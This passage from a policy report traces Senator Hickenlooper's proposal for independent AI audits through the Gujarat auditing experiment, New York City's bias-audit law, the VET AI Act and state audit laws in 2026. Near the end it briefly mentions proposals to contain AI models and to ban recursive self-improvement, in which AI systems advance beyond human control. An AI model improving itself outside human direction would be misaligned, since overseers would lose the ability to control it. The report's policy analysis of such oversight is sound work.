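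Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

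Gujarat already had a clear standard and certified auditors, much as Hickenlooper proposed for AI, but its audits were mostly unreliable until the incentives changed. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. AI would also be harder to check than smoke, because a second inspector can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, while two competent AI auditors might reasonably choose different tests. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that standards alone would be enough.

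The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a system similar to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that no company could pick a lenient one. Industry fees would fund the audits, but they would be opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide might stay out unless a law or their customers required them to join. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund with entry requirements for assessors, such as experience in red-teaming and good internal security.

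Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Brundage formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. The Decoder reported that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. These ties do not discredit the proposal, but they show how hard it is to find expertise and money independent of the industry. Letting people sue auditors for bad work is another way to discipline them, and NTIA thought good auditing might depend partly on that risk.

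For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the EU's AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside auditor. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) described these assessments as external.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

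The law settles some of what Hickenlooper left open. It makes the audit compulsory, specifies the minimum that must be calculated, and bars anyone who helped build or use the tool from auditing it. But employers still choose and pay the auditors, and the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules also leave largely open what access auditors should have and what evidence they should use. Nor do the rules settle whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

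Early compliance looked poor. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. Some employers did stop using the tools in response to the law, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

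In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144 "ineffective" in a published review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The review also criticised the department's handling of complaints. Complaints are a weak safeguard because applicants often do not know that software has screened them.

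The department has since become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Tougher enforcement could make more employers publish audits, but only a change in the law could stop them from using a tool that had done badly in one.

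## How the speech was received and what became of the proposal

### Questions in Boulder

After the speech, Brad Bernthal questioned Hickenlooper about the law, start-ups, party politics, international cooperation and jobs, then took four questions from the audience. Nobody asked who would audit AI companies or how the audits would work.

Bernthal asked whether Congress could pass the plan. Hickenlooper said it "would have to be bipartisan", according to the Silicon Flatirons transcript, and described the dinners he hosted near the Capitol for three or four senators from each party. He thought many moderates in both parties were willing to work together but needed protection from primary challengers.

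A student asked which technologies besides AI needed international work. Hickenlooper talked about space debris and then, less relevantly, about apprenticeships. Another audience member asked whether government could get ahead of new technology instead of reacting to it. In his answer, he called for "an audit with consequences" and added that some of the bad actors would be "pretty small companies that can do horrendous damage". This is in some tension with his wish to spare start-ups from long rules, because an exemption for small companies would cover some of those he feared.

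Blake Reid's doubts about labels for AI images came from experience with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a similar attempt to protect information attached to digital works. Hickenlooper replied that newspapers in the Civil War printed speeches Abraham Lincoln never gave, and that people who spotted a fake pressed the paper for a disclaimer. He said that remedy would now come too late, and that government would have to decide faster and would probably make more mistakes. His speech had not mentioned this drawback of regulating early.

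The last question, about liability for terrorist propaganda, drew a joke that Elon Musk would be at fault in every case. Hickenlooper then interrupted Bernthal's closing thanks to say he would return to Boulder within weeks to hear from people who could tell him what he had got wrong.

### Press coverage and the June interview

The speech received modest coverage, mostly in the technology and policy press. *ICYMI* (2024), a round-up that Sen. John Hickenlooper's office published four days later, has seven items, two of which are about letters he had sent on other matters. The other five came from Axios, Politico, the trade publication Inside AI Policy and a Denver television station. National newspapers probably didn't cover the speech, since his office would have had good reason to include any that did.

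Axios gave the audit proposal the most attention but got part of the argument wrong. It reported that Hickenlooper wanted audits because AI models were using people's data "in ways we never imagined and certainly never consented to". He had said this about social media companies, roughly five minutes before he mentioned auditors. He wanted audits because he thought the country could not rely on companies' reports about themselves. His office reprinted Axios's passage about data without correcting it. Axios also wrote that he considered NIST "only" the "tip of the spear" in AI safety, but he had used the phrase as praise.

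The office's own summary described auditors who could "audit and certify" companies' compliance, whereas in the speech Hickenlooper proposed certifying the auditors themselves. The local Axios article *Colorado leaders want a crackdown on AI and deepfakes* discussed the speech alongside a state bill on election deepfakes but did not mention the audits.

Four months later, on 12 June 2024, Jake Sherman of Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, asked Hickenlooper what kind of third party could oversee AI. "Well, I mean, it's got to be somebody," he answered, comparing self-regulation to letting high school students grade their own papers. The Center for AI Policy's *Hickenlooper on AI Auditing Standards* (2024) reported the exchange and endorsed his position. The centre, which campaigned for AI safety legislation, wanted a law requiring independent experts to audit all generative AI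 systems against federal safety standards. No general federal standards of this kind existed, and Hickenlooper still had not said who the experts would be.

### What the VET AI Act would do

Hickenlooper expanded on the proposal in July 2024, when he introduced the VET AI Act with Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. His office linked the bill to the Boulder speech and again compared AI evaluators with those in the financial industry.

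In the bill, "assurance" means an evaluation that verifies claims about an AI system or looks for faults in it. An independent outsider carries out external assurance, which is close to what Hickenlooper had called an audit. In internal assurance, a company's own staff evaluate its system, and their reporting lines are supposed to keep them impartial.

Under the current version, the U.S. Senate's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the government would proceed in this order:

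1. Within a year of the bill becoming law, NIST would develop voluntary guidelines for both kinds of assurance. They would address privacy, harm to individuals, the quality of datasets, documentation and company governance. NIST would also recommend how companies should decide when to evaluate a system and how much information to give the evaluator. It would have to seek public comment on a draft and review the guidelines at least every two years.
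2. Within 90 days of publication, the Commerce Secretary would set up an advisory committee of up to 20 people, including AI developers, organisations that assess AI, consumer advocates and labour representatives. The committee would study how other fields license or accredit the organisations that check compliance. A year later it would recommend what qualifications, licences and independence AI evaluators should have.
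3. Also within 90 days of publication, the Secretary would begin a study of the organisations that do this work. It would examine whether they had enough staff, tools and computing power, how much demand there was, and whether laboratories that NIST already accredits could take some of it on. The report would be due within a year.

Even if the bill had become law on 31 July 2025, the day Hickenlooper reintroduced it, the committee's recommendations would not have been due until late October 2027.

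The bill also defines a "nonaffiliated third party" as one that has no common ownership or control with the company that develops or deploys the system, shares no employees with it, and can show that it is financially independent of it. The evaluator must also have expertise in data privacy, security and AI risk management, and know the type of system in question.

This test would exclude a developer's subsidiary. Like the AEF-1 standard, it probably would not exclude an evaluator who had left the developer a week earlier. The bill does not define financial independence, so NIST or the advisory committee would have to decide how much income an evaluator could receive from one client. A company could still hire an evaluator who failed the test, but the work would not count as external assurance.

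The bill differs from the speech on most of the main points:

| | Boulder speech | VET AI Act, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Generative AI | AI systems of every kind |
| What outsiders would check | Claims to comply with federal law | Claims about how a system works and was tested, plus faults, vulnerabilities and harm to society |
| Duty to have an audit | Apparently yes | None |
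| Fitness of auditors | A "path to certification" | Recommendations from an advisory committee |
| Result of a bad audit | Unspecified "consequences" | Guidance on disclosing results and correcting faults |

The bill would let evaluators look for a wider range of problems than the speech proposed, since an AI system can harm society without breaking a law. But it would impose no requirements on AI companies. It would also give official guidance to companies evaluating themselves, although Hickenlooper had called self-evaluation inadequate on its own. The Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members do this kind of work inside organisations, said it had supplied language for the bill.

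The Senate Commerce Committee removed one of the bill's stronger provisions in 2024. Under the original text, NIST's guidelines would have recommended qualifications, licensing and accountability for auditors, and outside evaluators would have had to qualify under those guidelines. The marked-up *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024) left the subject to the advisory committee, so recommendations on who was fit to audit would come more than a year later. The Commerce Committee also removed harm to society from the list of things internal evaluators should look for, but kept it for outside evaluators. Hickenlooper's 2025 bill follows the amended text.

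### The case for voluntary guidelines, and the critics

Capito argued that voluntary guidelines "will only help the development of systems that choose to adopt them". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said the guidelines would help make American AI systems among the most trusted in the world. Dan Correa of the Federation of American Scientists valued the certainty the guidelines would give developers and auditors while the country worked out how to regulate AI.

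There is a good practical argument for this order, because a law requiring audits achieves little if nobody agrees how to do one. The weakness, evident in Capito's phrase, is that a company with something to hide could choose not to adopt the guidelines.

The bill won support from groups that often disagree about regulation, including technology trade associations and the Center for AI Policy, probably partly because it required little of anyone. The center had asked for compulsory audits in June. In July it said the bill "would solve this problem" of outsiders being unable to tell whether a company's evaluations were complete and honest. That overstated what the bill would do, because a company could still refuse to let an outsider check.

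R Street, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, described the bill in *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill* as a mixture of "hard law" (formal regulation) and "soft law" (such as voluntary standards and best practices). The bill is mostly soft law, since its only firm duties fall on the government. R Street praised Hickenlooper for not mandating audits. It thought rigid audits could be costly and political, and that no metric could establish the scientifically correct amount of privacy or safety in an algorithm.

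R Street worried mainly about what might follow the bill. It argued that NIST's standards are widely accepted because they are collaborative and voluntary, and that Congress could undermine that acceptance by adding enforcement. The Commerce Department might even become a de facto regulator, steering companies through supposedly optional guidance. Hickenlooper had also co-sponsored John Thune's bill, which did include fines, and R Street pointed out that auditors might one day use that bill's standards as benchmarks. The disagreement is therefore more about the next step than about the bill itself. R Street wanted Congress to stop at voluntary guidelines, whereas Hickenlooper had told his audience in Boulder that audits needed consequences.

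Nonnecke (2024), a technology-policy researcher at Berkeley, was more sympathetic to auditing in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, but worried about whether auditors would measure the right things. (Despite the title, the bill mandated no audits.) Nonnecke called AI a "socio-technical" problem, meaning that harm depends on how people build and use a system as well as on its code. An auditor has to turn a vague risk into something measurable, and may miss whatever the measure leaves out. For example, NIST had identified more than 50 types of bias, and correcting one can create another.

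Nonnecke also warned that early audits could set bad precedents. Many AI companies already used NIST's risk framework, but its flexibility left them unsure what good practice looked like, and better standards would take years. Nonnecke thought that without strict criteria for auditors, AI auditing could also repeat the conflicts of interest seen in financial auditing. Nonnecke considered the advisory committee one of the bill's best features, but it could only make recommendations, so someone else would have to turn them into rules.

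### Two attempts in the Senate

The bill moved quickly at first. The Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote on 31 July 2024, a week after its introduction, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). "Without sensible guardrails or standards, it's the Wild West out there," Hickenlooper said in his office's *Hickenlooper AI Bill & Six Other Hick Bills Pass Senate Committee* (2024).

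Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, thought several of the ten AI bills it approved that day would move the country towards European-style regulation, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) reported that he would oppose the bills on the Senate floor unless their sponsors amended them. The Senate also had little time left before the November elections. The committee formally sent the VET AI Act to the full Senate on 18 December, but the Senate never voted on it, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

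Hickenlooper and Capito reintroduced the bill on 31 July 2025. "The horse is already out of the barn when it comes to AI," Hickenlooper said, according to MeriTalk. Capito's office said she looked forward to committee approval "soon", but by then Republicans controlled the Senate and Cruz chaired the committee.

The second attempt has gone more slowly. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, joined as co-sponsors on 26 February 2026, but the bill's record shows no committee action after its referral (GovInfo, 2025). LegiScan's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) still listed it as pending in committee at the end of August 2026. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, Hickenlooper will have to reintroduce it.

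### Audit laws and proposals in 2026

Illinois went further than the VET AI Act in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. From 2028, large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, must have an independent audit every year. They must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually. The law sets requirements for accessing, retaining and publishing audit results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

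Other states addressed who would do the auditing. California passed one measure to develop auditing standards and another to create a register of AI auditors, which will bar unregistered firms from offering or conducting audits. Virginia told a legislative commission to investigate licensing and recommend a law. These measures deal with the "criteria" and "path to certification" that Hickenlooper had called for, and California's register is stronger than anything in his bill. But there is no evidence that the speech influenced any of the three states. Many people had proposed AI audits by then, some of them before Hickenlooper.

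The Illinois law raises the same question Sherman put to Hickenlooper in 2024 about who can do the audits. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning what AI evaluators do, while California and dozens of countries sought mandatory audits. In September the Federation of American Scientists, which had endorsed the VET AI Act two years earlier, wrote that AI safety claims still rested on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies had picked. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) said that even skilled assessors struggle to design tests that reliably measure what they intend. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, but the deadline does not guarantee that independent auditors or good tests will be available by then.

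The law applies to large frontier developers, so it also leaves out most of the "pretty small companies" that Hickenlooper had said in Boulder could do terrible damage.

Members of Congress produced several competing plans in 2026:

- **June.** Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
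- **July.** A bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced it to a broader bill, the Great American AI Act.
- **August.** Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.
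- **October.** Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that looked to the federal government to test AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Outside Congress, a coalition called for mandatory audits in a September letter. The federal plans could spread audits across the country or hinder them. For example, a three-year override of state laws might prevent the Illinois audits from starting on time, depending on its wording. Government testing could replace some private audits, or it could give auditors results to build on.

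### Hickenlooper's position in November 2026

By November 2026 Hickenlooper was talking about stronger measures than audits. On 16 November, two weeks after his re-election, he told a Fortune conference that "maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited", Gioino reported. He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, which can then make further improvements. He still wanted American frontier AI to be the best in the world and thought it good that the labs were moving fast.

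He also noted that the government regulates nuclear weapons and has rules for aircraft before they enter service. An aircraft maker needs federal approval of a new design, which is much stricter than an outside check of the maker's claims. If Congress treated AI the same way, developers would need permission to release a model. Hickenlooper said only that Congress should look at what "fundamental safeguards" to adopt, and did not propose requiring such permission.

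Three days later, Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the contest for Senate majority leader, as Democrats had just won control of the chamber. In the letter, which his office published, he said the next leader should have a plan for regulating AI from the first day. He said the plan should support "a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem", reduce the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and set clear rules for holding AI companies accountable.

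Hickenlooper therefore still supported outside evaluation nearly three years after the speech. The phrase could mean voluntary assurance, as in his VET AI Act, or compulsory audits, as in Illinois. He did not say which he meant, and he did not mention the bill.

He also suggested a Senate select committee on AI that would work alongside the existing committees, with enough power and resources to help the Senate keep up with the technology. In Boulder he had said that AI legislation would have to be bipartisan, but this letter was to fellow Democrats, and he argued that the committee would help position them as the party Americans trust. The two aims don't necessarily conflict, though President Trump would still have to sign any bill unless Congress could override his veto.

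The letter's most drastic idea was to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement" so that AI systems could not advance by themselves beyond human control. Hickenlooper did not define what the ban would cover. AI companies already use their models to speed up research, so banning all such help would stop much of their ordinary work. A ban only on systems that improve themselves without human direction would be more practical, but someone would have to determine how much direction humans were actually giving. Outside evaluators could help with that only if they had access to a company's internal research as well as its products.
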